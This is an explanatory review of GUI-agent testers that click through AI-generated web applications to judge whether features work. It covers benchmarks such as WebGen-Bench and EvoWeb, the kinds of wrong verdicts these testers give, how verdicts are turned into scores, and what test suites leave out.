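# GUI agents as automated functional testers for generated web applications, and how far their verdicts can be trusted

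## What is a GUI-agent tester, and why use one on generated web applications?

A GUI-agent tester is an AI system that tests software through its graphical user interface (GUI), the buttons, menus and forms that a person sees on a screen. The tester opens a running web application in a browser, clicks and types as a visitor would, observes the result, and judges whether a particular feature works. Researchers increasingly use these testers on generated applications, web applications that an AI model or coding agent has written from a request in plain language. A benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models) adds up the verdicts to score how well a model builds working software, so the score's reliability depends on how often the verdicts are right.

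### Building, looking right, and working

*WebGen-Bench* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 101 website requests, gives the example of a request for a site that sells travel tickets and hotel stays. Users should be able to log in, browse, and place, cancel and verify orders, and the site should have a light blue background with dark olive green components. The model returns a set of code files. The code may compile and the page may load with the right colors, but the order button may still do nothing. The person who made the request often has no programming background and can't check the button by reading the code, so someone has to try placing an order on the site.

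A generated web application can build successfully and still fail when it runs. *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models extend 32 web applications through ten successive requests each. No model left a broken build after more than 3.1% of requests. Runtime errors, which appear only while the application is running in a browser, ranged from 0.5% to 36.6% of requests across models, and the model with the highest rate had a build-failure rate of just 2.5%.

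Most failed tests involved no crash, at least for the four models whose failures Nukrai and colleagues broke down by type. Another model classified the failures, so the shares are approximate. The most common problem was a missing record, page or control. In 7 to 12% of failures, the application accepted an action but did not update, as when a booking goes through but the list of bookings stays empty. In a similar share, a control appeared on the page but did not respond when clicked.

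Looks are a poor guide too. On *WebGen-Bench*, the sites that Claude 3.5 Sonnet built with the coding tool Bolt.diy scored 52.0% on tests of colour and styling and 17.1% on tests of function. Bian, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Know Until You Click*, had a model grade screenshots of 49 generated projects for their appearance, and compared the grades with quality scores from human testers. The screenshot grades strayed from the human scores more than three times as far as the scores of an agent that had actually operated the projects. (The agent was their own system, AppEvalPilot, so they had some stake in the result, but the direction is hardly surprising.)

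### The parts of a test

A test case pairs an operation with the result that should follow. For the booking site, the operation might be ordering a hotel room for two nights, and the expected result would be that the order appears in the user's list of orders. *DiagEval* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes this as T = (I, O), where I is the input and O is the target output.

The tester can perceive the page in two forms, as a screenshot and as the DOM (Document Object Model). A screenshot shows layout, colour and icons, but only for the part of the page currently in view. The DOM is the browser's structured representation of the page's elements, such as a button, its label and the form that contains it. A program can read the DOM and act on it directly.

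A vision-language model takes in images and text and produces text. By itself, it can only describe the booking page and suggest a next step. It becomes an agent when surrounding software repeatedly turns its output into clicks and keystrokes and returns the changed page to it, until it reaches a conclusion. The model in this role is the evaluator model, as distinct from the model that wrote the application. The same model can fill both roles, as in *EvoWeb*, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the default evaluator and also one of the 14 models whose applications it tests. A "GUI-agent tester" is the evaluator model together with its browser, its instructions and the rule that turns its answers into scores.

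Each test run produces a trajectory, the recorded sequence of the agent's observations and actions. Hong and colleagues write this as τ = (o₀, a₀, …, o_N), where each o is an observation and each a is an action. The tester uses the trajectory to reach a verdict on the test case. In *WebGen-Bench* and *EvoWeb*, the verdict is YES, PARTIAL or NO.

In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether an observed result is correct. In a conventional automated test, the oracle is a line of code, such as a check that the order list now contains one entry. In a GUI-agent test, the oracle combines a statement of the expected result, written beforehand, with the evaluator model's judgment of whether the screen satisfies it. Using a model's judgment lets a single test case apply to a hundred differently designed booking sites, but the model can misjudge the screen in a way that a line of code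 comparing two numbers cannot.

### Why scripts written in advance fit poorly

Web developers have automated this kind of check for decades with scripts that find an element by a fixed name in the DOM, click it and inspect the result. These scripts only work if the names are known in advance, and every model picks its own layout, labels and element names. A benchmark can get around this by specifying the names in the task. One task in Web-Bench, an older script-based benchmark, specifies a component called BlogList, a class name of "list-item" for the titles and a width of 300 pixels, which are details a customer wouldn't normally give. A comparable *EvoWeb* request asks only for a pin toggle that floats a link to the top of its group. One model might label that control "Pin" and another might draw a star, so a script that looks for the word would fail a correct application. Tran, Nashold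 and colleagues (2026) chose a browser agent over scripts for this reason in *Vibe Code Bench*, and Bian and colleagues likewise call scripted evaluation brittle because layouts and interaction flows vary so much. Bardet, Zermache and colleagues (2026), in *Specializing LLM Agents for Natural Language GUI Test Execution*, also point out that an agent which executes plain-language tests directly can reduce the work of writing scripts and keeping them up to date.

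### The cost of people, and the people who remain

Human testers handle unfamiliar layouts easily, but they are slow. Lu and colleagues estimate that one test case takes at least 60 seconds by hand, so testing one model once on all 647 cases in *WebGen-Bench* would take about 10.8 hours and cost about $377.8. They report results for 16 combinations of model and coding tool, which at the same rate would take roughly 170 hours and cost $6,000, or somewhat less because some sites never started and needed no testing. Re-running the benchmark after each change to a system would add the same time and cost again.

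Judging software by hand can be much slower than that. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked three experts to assess the output of three coding systems on 55 AI-development tasks. The first round took about 58 hours of work. Pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10 to 30% of their judgments, and they spent another 28.5 hours debating until they reached a consensus. An automated judge saved over 97% of both the time and the cost.

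Not every GUI-agent tester is that cheap. Human testing on *WebGen-Bench* works out at an estimated $0.58 per test case. Tran and colleagues report evaluator costs from $0.093 per workflow with GPT-5.2 to $1.48 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their workflows are longer than *WebGen-Bench* cases, at about ten steps each, so the comparison is loose, but $1.48 is not clearly cheaper than human testing. The GPT-5.2 evaluator also agreed with human testers far less often than the others they tried. AppEvalPilot is much cheaper, at about $0.26 and nine minutes for an entire application, or perhaps one or two cents per test case.

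The speed advantage is similarly small unless the tests run in parallel. *EvoWeb* involves about 1,600 browser tests per model, and Nukrai and colleagues put the whole evaluation at about 20 hours on one machine running the tests one at a time. A person spending a minute on each test would need about 27 hours. Running the tests in parallel brings the time under two hours, and a laboratory can rent more machines for an afternoon much more easily than it can hire and train ten more testers.

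A phrase like "without human annotators" applies only to running the tests, because people also help prepare them and check the verdicts afterwards. For *WebGen-Bench*, GPT-4o drafted the test cases, then two doctoral students independently reviewed and corrected them and discussed their differences. For *Vibe Code Bench*, two product managers accepted, modified or rejected every test. The *EvoWeb* team inspected about 200 test runs by hand while designing the benchmark, and dropped whatever their tester could not operate, such as sliders and drag-and-drop. For *TeleGen* (2026), which presents a method for improving generated applications with data recorded while they run, one annotator re-judged 60 cases without seeing the tester's rulings first.

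### Two kinds of wrong verdict

A verdict can go wrong in two directions.

| | Tester rules that it works | Tester rules that it is broken |
|---|---|---|
| **The feature works** | correct pass | false fail |
| **The feature is broken** | false pass | correct fail |

A NO is a false fail if the booking site takes orders properly but the agent never finds the order button, and a YES is a false pass if the site displays "Booking confirmed" but stores nothing. PARTIAL is neither a pass nor a fail, and *WebGen-Bench* and *EvoWeb* both count it as half a pass.

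The plain names are worth keeping because "false positive" and "false negative" can swap meanings between neighbouring fields. In benchmarks of generated applications, "positive" usually means that the feature works, so Hong and colleagues call a working feature judged broken a false negative. In software testing, "positive" often means that the tester reported a bug, so the same error is a false positive. *WebTestPilot* (2026), on an agent for testing websites, follows the software-testing convention when it gives precision (the share of reported bugs that are real) and recall (the share of real bugs that the tester reported). A reader who assumes the wrong convention could take a low false-positive rate to mean that few working features were judged broken, when it means that few broken features were judged working, or the reverse.

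The quality of the applications also affects which error a tester has more chances to make, because a false fail requires a working feature and a false pass requires a broken one. In 2025 the best general-purpose model on *WebGen-Bench* scored 27.8%, so most test cases involved broken features and there were more chances for false passes. By October 2026 the tester judged 493 of the same 647 cases successful for applications built with *TeleGen*. If those verdicts are roughly right, most cases now involve working features, and a tester that is as likely as before to fail a working feature will produce more false fails.

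### Where the method came from

Automated GUI testing is much older than language models. Early tools sent random clicks and keystrokes to a program to see what broke, followed hand-written rules, or recorded a session and replayed it. The survey *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) dates one record-and-replay tool to 2000 and Selenium, which scripts a web browser, to 2004. Selenium is still in use, and the *EvoWeb* tester operates its browser through it. *SpecOps* (2026) lists the other main branches, including methods that map a program's states as a graph and explore it systematically, newer scripting suites such as Playwright and Cypress, and recent commercial products that add a language model.

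Language models made it possible to give an instruction instead of a script. The survey treats 2023 as the turning point. *WebVoyager* (2024), which appeared that January, introduced an agent that worked from screenshots and text and completed 59.1% of a set of tasks on 15 popular websites. It also used GPT-4V, a vision-language model, to judge whether the agent had succeeded, and those judgements agreed with human ones 85.3% of the time. Later that year, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a desktop computer. Also that year, Zhuge and colleagues proposed that agents should evaluate the software that other agents write, though their own judge worked from files and development records and did not click through the software.

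In 2025 Lu and colleagues combined the two ideas by using *WebVoyager* as the tester in *WebGen-Bench*. AppEvalPilot followed a few months later, then *Vibe Code Bench* and *EvoWeb* in 2026. *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (2026) calls the use of GUI agents a growing trend among web-generation benchmarks, and attributes it to bugs that show up only in use, even though the code looks correct.

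A web agent booking a room on a real travel site can safely assume that the site works. When something unexpected happens, it attributes the problem to its own action and tries again, according to *GUITAR-Bench* (2026). An agent testing a site must also consider that the site may be at fault. Hong and colleagues give the example of a button that looks the same after a click. The button may be broken, the click may have landed in the wrong place, or the change may have happened out of view. Some studies have checked the agents now serving as graders against human judgment. Lu and colleagues had three people re-test by hand the sites generated by three models, and Nukrai and colleagues compared 300 of their tester's verdicts with human labels. *GUITAR-Bench* therefore goes too far, for the field as a whole, in describing the reliability of these agents as unmeasured.

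## How does the agent run a test and reach a verdict?

Before the agent can test an application, the benchmark's software must install the libraries that the coding model's files depend on, compile the files, and serve the result at an address a browser can open. The agent then alternates between looking at the page and acting on it until it reaches a verdict on the test case or runs out of steps.

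### Starting the application

*WebUIProof* (Tsai, Mao et al., 2026) describes the build in unusual detail. Its benchmark has 219 tasks and about 3,000 tests. For ordinary web pages, the software searches the model's output for valid code written with React (a popular library for building interfaces). It then places the code in a new project with a fixed set of libraries, compiles the project into static files and serves them. An application can fail at this stage for reasons unrelated to its features. For example, the build fails if the code imports a charting library that the project lacks, even though the same code might have run elsewhere.

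Other benchmarks make startup part of the coding agent's job. *Vision2Web* (He, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which asks coding agents to rebuild real websites from images of the pages, requires a script that starts the site on a fixed port. A deployment fails if it takes more than ten minutes or produces an error. *VISTA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether coding agents can turn design files into working web and Android applications, requires a single command that starts everything on the web side, including the database. The coding agent must also list which address shows which page. If a web application has a login, the agent must create exactly one account in advance, because the tester can't test anything behind the login without one.

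The tester then opens the address in a browser, usually without a visible window. Ideally the session is fresh, with no cookies or saved data from earlier tests. But a fresh session does not reset the application. Guo and colleagues require a database that keeps its records across restarts, so a record added in one test could appear in the next unless someone resets the database too.

Nukrai and colleagues specify the starting records in the request to the coding model. If a test needs three bookings in a list, the application should already contain them. The tester doesn't have to create them by clicking, so a set-up mistake can't be counted as a failure of the feature under test.

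### Looking at the page and acting on it

The testers in *WebGen-Bench*, *EvoWeb*, *WebUIProof* and *Vision2Web* all build on WebVoyager, so they share most of the same loop. As Tsai and colleagues describe it, the software takes a screenshot at each step and runs a short script in the page to find the elements a visitor could operate, such as buttons, links and text boxes. It then draws a numbered box around each one on the screenshot. The marked screenshot is called a Set-of-Marks view.

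Because the elements are numbered, the model doesn't have to estimate the pixel position of a button's center. It only has to output something like "Click 4", and a browser-control tool such as Selenium or Playwright finds element 4 and clicks it. But an element without a number is hard to reach, and the program that looks for clickable elements could miss a button if the coding model built it from a plain block of text.

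The evaluator model replies with a brief line of reasoning and exactly one action. In *WebUIProof* it can click, type, scroll, hover, wait five seconds, go back a page, or give its final answer. The paper's main text also lists selecting and dragging, and it names Playwright where the appendix names Selenium, so the exact set-up is a little unclear. The type action clears the box before typing and presses Enter afterwards. The hover action can target a position inside an element, such as 75% of the way across and halfway down, because the points on a chart often have no element of their own.

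The software carries out the action, the page updates, and the next step begins with a new screenshot and new numbers. The delay between a screenshot and the action based on it rarely matters for a form, but Bian and colleagues report a space-shooter game in which the scene had already changed by the time their agent acted.

The DOM can supply a lot that a screenshot lacks:

- content further down the page
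- the address behind a link
- the name of a button that shows only an icon
- whether a control is disabled

The first of these matters most on long pages. *LongWebBench* (2026), a benchmark for long generated pages, checks structure across several viewports. A viewport is the part of a page visible in the window at one time. The agent from He and colleagues receives two screenshots at every step, one of the current viewport and one of the full page.

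A screenshot can show problems that are not obvious from the DOM, such as a pop-up covering a button, white text on a white background, or an image that failed to load. The difference is greatest for graphics drawn on a canvas, a single page element that a program draws on. One *WebUIProof* task is to build a spiral galaxy from thousands of colored particles and let visitors rotate it with the mouse. The DOM contains only one canvas element for the whole galaxy, and that element may be identical whether or not the galaxy turns.

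Neither the screenshot nor the DOM shows what the server has stored. When a user adds an item to a list, the page may display it immediately and send it to the server in the background. If the server never stores the item, both views will still show it. Reloading the page is a partial check, which the *Vision2Web* agent can do with its refresh action. But an item that still appears after a reload may be stored in the browser rather than in the server's database. Opening the site in a second, clean browser would help to tell these apart, though even that is indirect evidence.

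### Ruling, and running out of steps

In *WebGen-Bench*, Lu and colleagues give the agent one task and one expected result. They instruct it to attempt the task as a user would, to try more than once if necessary, and to interact with the site at most 15 times. It must then answer YES if it fully achieved the expected result, PARTIAL if it achieved only some aspects, and NO if it achieved none. They chose Qwen2.5-VL-32B-Instruct, an open model, as the evaluator partly for its low cost. Nukrai and colleagues follow the same protocol with a stronger evaluator.

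Letting the agent retry keeps it from failing a working feature because of one badly aimed click, but the agent can also give a YES to a button that responds only on the third click.

If the agent reaches the limit without ruling, the software sends a second prompt that repeats the expected result and asks for one of the same three answers, none of which is "could not tell". An agent that spends all 15 interactions looking for a settings page and never reaches the feature must still answer, and NO fits most literally because the expected result did not occur. So a NO can mean that the agent saw the feature fail or that it never reached the feature. A higher limit should make the second case rarer, and Tsai and colleagues found that agreement with human judges rose with the number of steps.

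Bian and colleagues let AppEvalPilot label a result "Uncertain". This earns zero points, the same as a failure, but someone reading the records can tell the two apart.

### An invented test, from start to finish

The following example is invented. Someone has asked a coding model for a to-do list, and the finished application opens with two tasks, "Pay rent" (done) and "Call dentist" (not done). The test case is:

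- **Task:** Add a task called "Buy milk", mark it done, and filter the list by done.
- **Expected result:** The list shows "Buy milk" and other completed tasks, and no unfinished ones.

The agent has the *WebUIProof* actions and the *WebGen-Bench* instructions. The application works correctly.

| Step | On the screen | Action | Where an error could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | An empty window, then the list | The software opens the address | The page is still loading at the first screenshot, or the list contains tasks from an earlier test |
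| 1 | Text box (0), Add (1), All (2), Active (3), Done (4), and checkboxes for "Pay rent" (5) and "Call dentist" (6) | Type "Buy milk" into 0 | The text box has no number, or overlapping labels lead the model to choose the wrong one |
| 2 | "Buy milk" at the top of the list with checkbox 5; the older checkboxes are now 6 and 7 | Click 5 | The agent clicks Add as well and creates a second task, or uses an old number and ticks the wrong task |
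| 3 | "Buy milk" ticked and crossed out | Click 4 | The screenshot is too early to show the tick, so the agent clicks the checkbox again and removes it |
| 4 | "Buy milk" and "Pay rent"; "Call dentist" has gone | Answer YES | The model misreads the list, or applies a stricter or looser standard than the test's author intended |

The run needs three interactions and an answer, well within the limit of 15, but a small slip could change the verdict. The easiest slip to overlook is a second click on the checkbox at step 3, which would mark the task as not done again. The Done filter would then correctly leave out "Buy milk". Unless the agent noticed its mistake and tried again, it would probably report a false fail, and its last screenshot would seem to support that verdict.

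The test also depends on the starting list containing an unfinished task, "Call dentist", which a working Done filter should hide. If the application had opened with no tasks, the list would show only "Buy milk" after the agent added and ticked it, whether or not the filter worked. A Done button that did nothing would then pass.

Suppose the filter is broken, so the Done button lights up but all three tasks stay on the screen. The agent might click again or wait a few seconds, and then it has to choose between NO and PARTIAL. Adding the task and marking it done both worked, which suggests PARTIAL. But the list still has an unfinished task, and the expected result is a list without any, so NO also seems reasonable. The instructions don't make clear which verdict is right, and the choice changes the score by half a point.

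The YES is correct, but the agent never reloaded the page, so we can't tell from this test whether "Buy milk" will still be there tomorrow.

### From verdicts to a score

Lu and colleagues turn the verdicts into a single percentage, which they call accuracy:

Accuracy = (YES + 0.5 × PARTIAL) / total × 100%

Here YES and PARTIAL are the numbers of test cases with those verdicts, and the total is the number of all cases. For the sites that Claude 3.5 Sonnet built with Bolt.diy, 22.6% of cases received YES, 7.6% received PARTIAL and 64.1% received NO, so the score was 22.6 + 7.6/2 = 26.4%. The remaining 5.7% belonged to sites that never started. Those cases count toward the total and score zero, although no agent tested them.

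This rule makes a large difference for some models. With o3-mini, sites that never started accounted for 38.6% of the test cases, and the overall score was 19.6%. If only the sites that started counted, o3-mini would score about 32%, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 28% and DeepSeek-R1 at 29%. In the published results it trails both. The sites that started may have been the easier ones, so the 32% could be too high. Giving zero seems fair from the user's point of view, since they can't use a site that won't start, but the 19.6% therefore combines failures to start with features that don't work.

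The newer benchmarks treat failed starts much the same way. In *WebUIProof*, 30.4% of the general web interfaces that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote failed to build, and Tsai and colleagues counted them as "no completion". The model's overall score was 46.1%, but it would be about 66% if only successful builds counted. Guo and colleagues give a component zero if its application doesn't launch or their evaluator can't reach its page.

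### How much each design leaves to the model

Bian and colleagues divide an evaluation into three steps. A person or program identifies test cases from the request and the code, runs them and records what happens, then judges that record to produce a score. Testers differ mainly in how much of this work they give to a model.

AppEvalPilot automates the whole process. A model writes 15 to 20 test cases from the request. An agent then works through them using screenshots and the accessibility tree, a text description of the interface's elements. The agent writes short Python scripts to move the mouse and press keys, which allows more complicated sequences of input than picking from numbered elements. Finally, a separate prompt converts the agent's findings into Yes, No or Uncertain.

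That last prompt contains the test case and the agent's written result, labeled as ground truth, but no screenshot. If the agent misreads the page, there is nothing to check its result against in the final judgment.

Bian and colleagues also give the agent some rules of thumb. One is to assume that it carried out each action correctly, so if the expected result doesn't appear, it should conclude that the feature is missing. This saves time, but the agent will count its own missed clicks as faults in the application. Another rule lets the agent check one of several similar links and assume the rest work, so it will sometimes pass a broken link.

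In *WebGen-Bench*, people decide on the test cases beforehand, but the agent still chooses its own steps and gives the verdict. He et al. consider this too loose, arguing that agents given only a vague objective, such as "test the login function", behave unstably and produce results that are hard to reproduce.

Their alternative in *Vision2Web* is a fixed workflow made up of test nodes. Each functional node has three parts, written ⟨O, A, V⟩: an objective, a list of guided actions, and the validations that must hold afterwards. One published workflow tests a forum. The agent logs in with a given phone number and opens the page for writing a post. It enters a title, picks the topic "Homes" and a sub-topic, and checks that all three choices appear. Next it submits the form with no content, which should produce an error message. Then it fills in the content, submits again, and checks that the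 new post appears with the right title and text. The functional score is the share of functional nodes that pass, with no half marks. (Separate visual nodes have another model compare the page with the original design.)

The whole workflow runs in one browser session, so later nodes depend on earlier ones. If the topic menu is broken, the final submission will probably fail too, and one defect will count as two failed nodes. He and colleagues limit this problem by putting distant parts of a site, such as product browsing and checkout, into separate workflows. At each node, the agent also receives the objectives and actions of the earlier nodes. The published algorithm does not give it their verdicts, so it would have to work out from the page whether an earlier step had failed.

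Guided actions also depend on knowing which controls the site should have. A *Vision2Web* test can include "Click the Continue button" because the coding agent worked from pictures of the site and a written specification. A *WebGen-Bench* request has no pictures, so its test cases can't name the controls in advance.

*WebUIProof* is stricter than *WebGen-Bench* in a similar way. The coding model receives a list of required elements, and each test states its preconditions, procedure and the assertions to check. In the examples that Tsai and colleagues print, the assertions are English sentences, not code. The agent finds the elements through the DOM, and at the end the evaluator model judges whether completion was full, partial or absent. In one test, the agent clicks a download button, which should produce a report file that matches the data on the page. The agent has no action for opening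 a file, so it can see that the click had some effect but can't easily check what the file contains.

*VISTA*, by Guo and colleagues, leaves the fewest decisions to a model, using fixed rules where the other testers use a vision-language model. People marked 8,487 interactive components in the designs, recording each one's position, the kind of interaction it should support and, if relevant, where it should lead. For web applications, the evaluator uses Playwright to look for a matching element in the DOM. It then runs a probe suited to the type of component, such as entering text in a field or switching a toggle, and checks for the expected change. Fixed rules can work here partly because the task descriptions give the coding agent identifiers to use, which reduces the naming problem that makes ordinary scripts fail.

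Each component receives a localization score L for being in the right place and a behavior score B for responding correctly, both between 0 and 1. The joint score for an application is the average of L × B over the components that count, so a component with B = 0 adds nothing to the total even if it is in the right place. Suppose a page has two buttons. One is exactly where it should be but does nothing (L = 1, B = 0), and the other is slightly out of place but works (L = 0.8, B = 1). The joint score is (0 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.4.

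Fixed rules can still be wrong. Guo and colleagues found that testing a navigation link by checking whether the page's address changes after a click misjudges single-page applications, which can replace their content without changing the address. The address can also change while the page shows only a fallback screen. When they compared the content before and after the click instead, agreement with human inspectors rose from 50% to 88% on a sample of 24 components.

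This kind of probe checks one component at a time. In the to-do list, it could show that the checkbox toggles and that the Done button changes the screen's content. It could easily miss a filter that shows the wrong tasks, because the content would still change. *LongWebBench* instead tests whether a page supports a user's goal over several steps, where a wrong list is more likely to affect the result. The longer sequence also gives the agent more chances to make a mistake.

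## What do the tests check, and what do they leave out?

A GUI-agent tester's score covers only the test cases that someone has written, even if all its verdicts are correct. If the cases for a booking site include placing an order and viewing it but not canceling it, the site can pass every test with a cancel button that does nothing.

### From a request to a list of cases

Lu and colleagues used GPT-4o to draft the 647 test cases in *WebGen-Bench*. They told it to write five to ten tasks with expected results for each request, with each task testing a single function. The tasks had to cover everything in the request, including the colors, and nothing that the request didn't explicitly call for. After the doctoral students revised the drafts, each request had between 4 and 11 cases. One case, for a site where people advertise their skills, is to search for users with a specific skill and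 check that the results show users who have it.

The ban on testing unrequested functions is fair to the coding models, which shouldn't lose points for leaving out a feature the customer never mentioned. But someone who asks for a hotel booking site also expects it to refuse a departure date before the arrival date, and probably wouldn't think to write that down. Lu and colleagues say some of their form tests cover validation, but their tests can easily miss a fault in something that everyone takes for granted.

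Two test suites written from the same request can also check different things. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) presents a coding system that writes its own tests from each *WebGen-Bench* request. The system wrote an average of 23.5 tests per application, compared with 6.4 in the original benchmark, mostly because it split the requirements more finely. Its tests still missed 72 of the benchmark's 647 cases, and 43 of those concerned functionality.

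### One score for function and appearance

*WebGen-Bench* has three types of test. Functional tests check that an action works, such as submitting a form or filtering a list. Data-display tests check that the page shows the right information, for example in a chart. Design tests check colors, consistency and sometimes how the page adapts to different screens. Overall accuracy weights every case equally, so a test for a light blue background counts as much as a test for a working checkout.

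These are the scores that Lu and colleagues report for four models, all using Bolt.diy:

| Type of test | Cases | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 339 | 17.1% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 11.4% |
| Data display | 186 | 26.3% | 29.3% | 28.2% | 25.5% |
| Design | 122 | 52.0% | 44.3% | 38.1% | 33.6% |
| All | 647 | 26.4% | 27.8% | 20.8% | 19.6% |

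Design tests make up 19% of the cases but account for about 37% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's points, while functional tests make up more than half of the cases and account for about 34%. Even if every verdict were correct, reading the model's 26.4% score as the share of features that work would overstate that share by about nine points.

The mixture also affects comparisons between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 1.4 points behind DeepSeek-R1 overall but 4 points behind on functional tests. DeepSeek-V3 beats o3-mini overall but loses to it on functional tests, although that difference is only about three cases.

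Newer benchmarks also combine the two. In *EvoWeb*, 32 of the 288 follow-up requests ask for a redesign across at least three pages, and Nukrai and colleagues attribute 18.3% of the failed tests of Fable 5, an Anthropic model, to styling. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *WebCraftBench*, publish separate scores for function, content and visual requirements, which makes it possible to look at function alone. In their overall score, though, the functional requirements have a weight of only one ninth. (Usability, which they judge separately from a record of the interactions, has a weight of one third.)

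### Tests that an agent can carry out

*EvoWeb*, released in October 2026, has the most detailed published rules for writing test cases. Nukrai and colleagues had Fable 5 write the follow-up requests and the tests together. Each request comes with five tests:

- three for the new feature
- one for how the new feature works with an earlier one
- one repeated from an earlier request

A separate AI agent checked each set of requests and tests against twelve rules, and Fable 5 had one chance to repair any violations. People then reviewed the results. The benchmark includes 32 of the 40 candidate applications.

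Some of the rules are meant to make the tests fair. A test can refer only to elements and values that the requests explicitly asked for, and its expected result must hold for any reasonable implementation. Other rules keep the tests easy to carry out. A test should take no more than about six operations, and the agent should never have to invent a value.

The starting records also help expose shallow work. An early request in each application specifies five to eight records, with exact names and values, so later tests can expect an exact answer. Fable 5 had to choose the records so that a naive implementation would give a different answer. In an invented example, a request lists five orders worth $40, $25, $60, $15 and $30, marks the $25 order as canceled, and asks for the total of all orders that still stand. The right answer is $145, and a page that adds up every order shows $170 and fails.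 Without fixed records, the test could only require a plausible total, and both totals would pass.

The choice of records matters just as much when a test checks order. For example, the request for a pin toggle requires an unpinned link to return to its old place in the group, not to the bottom. Suppose the group contains Newsletter and then Merch Store. The tester pins Merch Store, which moves to the top, and then unpins it. Its old place was the bottom, so a program that always sends unpinned links to the bottom would pass. With a third link below Merch Store, the same program would fail.

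Besides sliders and dragging, the rules also exclude hovering and keyboard navigation from tests. Requests can't involve logging in, uploading or downloading files, messaging, live data from other services or real-time synchronization, because each application has to run by itself in the browser.

Leaving these out probably makes the verdicts more reliable, because a NO on a slider test could mean either that the slider was broken or that the agent had failed to drag it. But it also limits the benchmark to what the agent can operate. Many real applications have a login page or a task board with cards that users drag between columns, and an *EvoWeb* score doesn't measure whether a model can build either. The restrictions also affect what the coding models have to build. For example, an *EvoWeb* application has a text box for the maximum price, where a shopper might expect a slider.

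### Can a correct application pass?

A badly written test can be impossible to pass, and two tests for the same request can contradict each other. Nukrai and colleagues checked for both problems by pooling the runs of the five strongest models. Every test received a full pass in at least two runs. For 284 of the 288 follow-up requests, a single application passed all five tests at the same point in its development, so those tests can't contradict each other. They inspected the other four by hand and found no conflicts.

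This is good evidence against impossible tests, but it relies on the tester's own verdicts, so an impossible test could get through if the tester wrongly passed it twice. The check also shows only that some application can pass, not that every correct one will. If a request is ambiguous and its test accepts only one reading, an application built on the other reading will fail, and the check won't detect the problem if two runs followed the expected reading.

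Ambiguity of this kind could favor Fable 5, which wrote the requests and tests and also leads the ranking. Its Grade, the benchmark's main score, is 0.694, just ahead of 0.684 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. When a request can mean two things, Fable 5 may interpret it the same way when building the app as it did when writing the request and its tests. The pooled runs include Fable 5's own, so they can't rule this out.

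Nukrai and colleagues don't test for such an advantage. They do replace the evaluator model with three models from other companies, and Fable 5 stays in first place each time. That addresses favoritism in judging the applications, but all the evaluators use the tests Fable 5 wrote. A direct check would be to have a different model write a second set of requests and tests and see whether the ranking changes.

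Some parts of the design should limit the problem. The ideas for features came from existing websites, Fable 5 never saw the finished applications when it wrote the tests, and people had the final say over the tests. Still, the size of any advantage is unknown, and even a slight one could account for a lead of 0.010. (Nukrai and colleagues decline to rank the top two anyway, because the gap is within the variation between runs.)

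### Counting elements, counting code

Tsai and colleagues measure a test suite's "test coverage rate", which is the share of required interface elements that appear in at least one test. An element counts if the agent operates it or the test checks something about it. The suite in *WebUIProof* has a rate of 97.23%.

Tsai and colleagues report 49.24% coverage for *WebGen-Bench* in a table that compares benchmarks, but 30.71% in a later analysis of free-form prompts taken from it. Both figures appear to use the same definition, and the difference isn't explained. The safest reading is that they found fewer than half of the elements covered.

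The comparison with 97.23% is also somewhat unfair, because the procedure behind that number should produce a figure close to 100%. To prepare the ordinary web tasks in *WebUIProof*, Tsai and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 build a sample page for each request. An agent explored the page, listed its elements and proposed tests. If an element didn't appear in any test, the agent had to write more tests for it.

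The test cases in *WebGen-Bench* follow the wording of the requests. The request for a stock-report site specifies reports on stocks that the user looks up, but doesn't mention the "Company Selector" button that *WebUIProof* lists for a similar site. Lu and colleagues may well be right that their cases cover every stated requirement, but the cases miss many elements that a finished page might have.

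An element can also count as covered without being tested properly. When a user picks a new company on the stock-report site, the price, the chart and the financial tables should all change. A test that picks one company and checks only the price covers the selector, even if the chart still shows the previous company. A test that checks whether the download button is navy blue covers the button, because the definition counts any check that mentions it. The rate is most useful for finding gaps, because if no test touches an element, its behavior is almost certainly untested. An element that a test does touch could still fail in most of the ways that matter.

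Liu and colleagues measure coverage by how much of an application's code runs during testing. They argue that any list of targets written in advance leaves all other behavior unchecked, so their agent explores each application without seeing the acceptance criteria. Counters inserted into the code record which parts have run. If three actions in a row run nothing new, a second model reads the code that has not yet run and suggests what to try next. On 360 applications that Claude Opus 5 had built, this guidance raised the median share of functions that ran from 91.9% to 94.3%.

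Code coverage can also miss faults. A function can run and return the wrong answer, and if the coding model forgot to write a cancel function, the application can reach 100% coverage without letting anyone cancel anything. *WebCraftBench* still relies on a list of criteria, 13.8 per request on average, which a judging agent compares with the recorded evidence to decide whether an application meets the request.

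### What short tests rarely reach

An application is functionally correct if it does what it should in every situation its users can reasonably get into. A test case checks one of those situations, usually with a single user, sensible input and little history. A benchmark therefore tests only part of the functional correctness that readers may take its score to measure.

The best-documented part of this gap is whether the site stores data. *FullStack-Agent* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the *WebGen-Bench* team, treats the failure to check this as a weakness of benchmarks like *WebGen-Bench*. It describes a generated site where a user can submit a form and see a success notice, although the site has no database. The paper's new benchmark keeps the 647 *WebGen-Bench* cases but counts a YES or PARTIAL only if the database log shows the activity that should accompany it.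 It also adds 604 tests that send requests straight to the server and 389 tests of the database.

A scripted test in *MA-Mesh* (2026) checks storage even more directly. On a library site, the script counts the lines in the file of borrowed books, clicks the button to confirm a loan, and counts again. The second count has to be higher. Like other scripts, it relies on names fixed in advance, in this case the names of the file and the button.

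*EvoWeb* can't test server storage because its applications keep their data in the browser. Nukrai and colleagues also start every test in a fresh browser session, so no test can check for data that a user saved in an earlier one.

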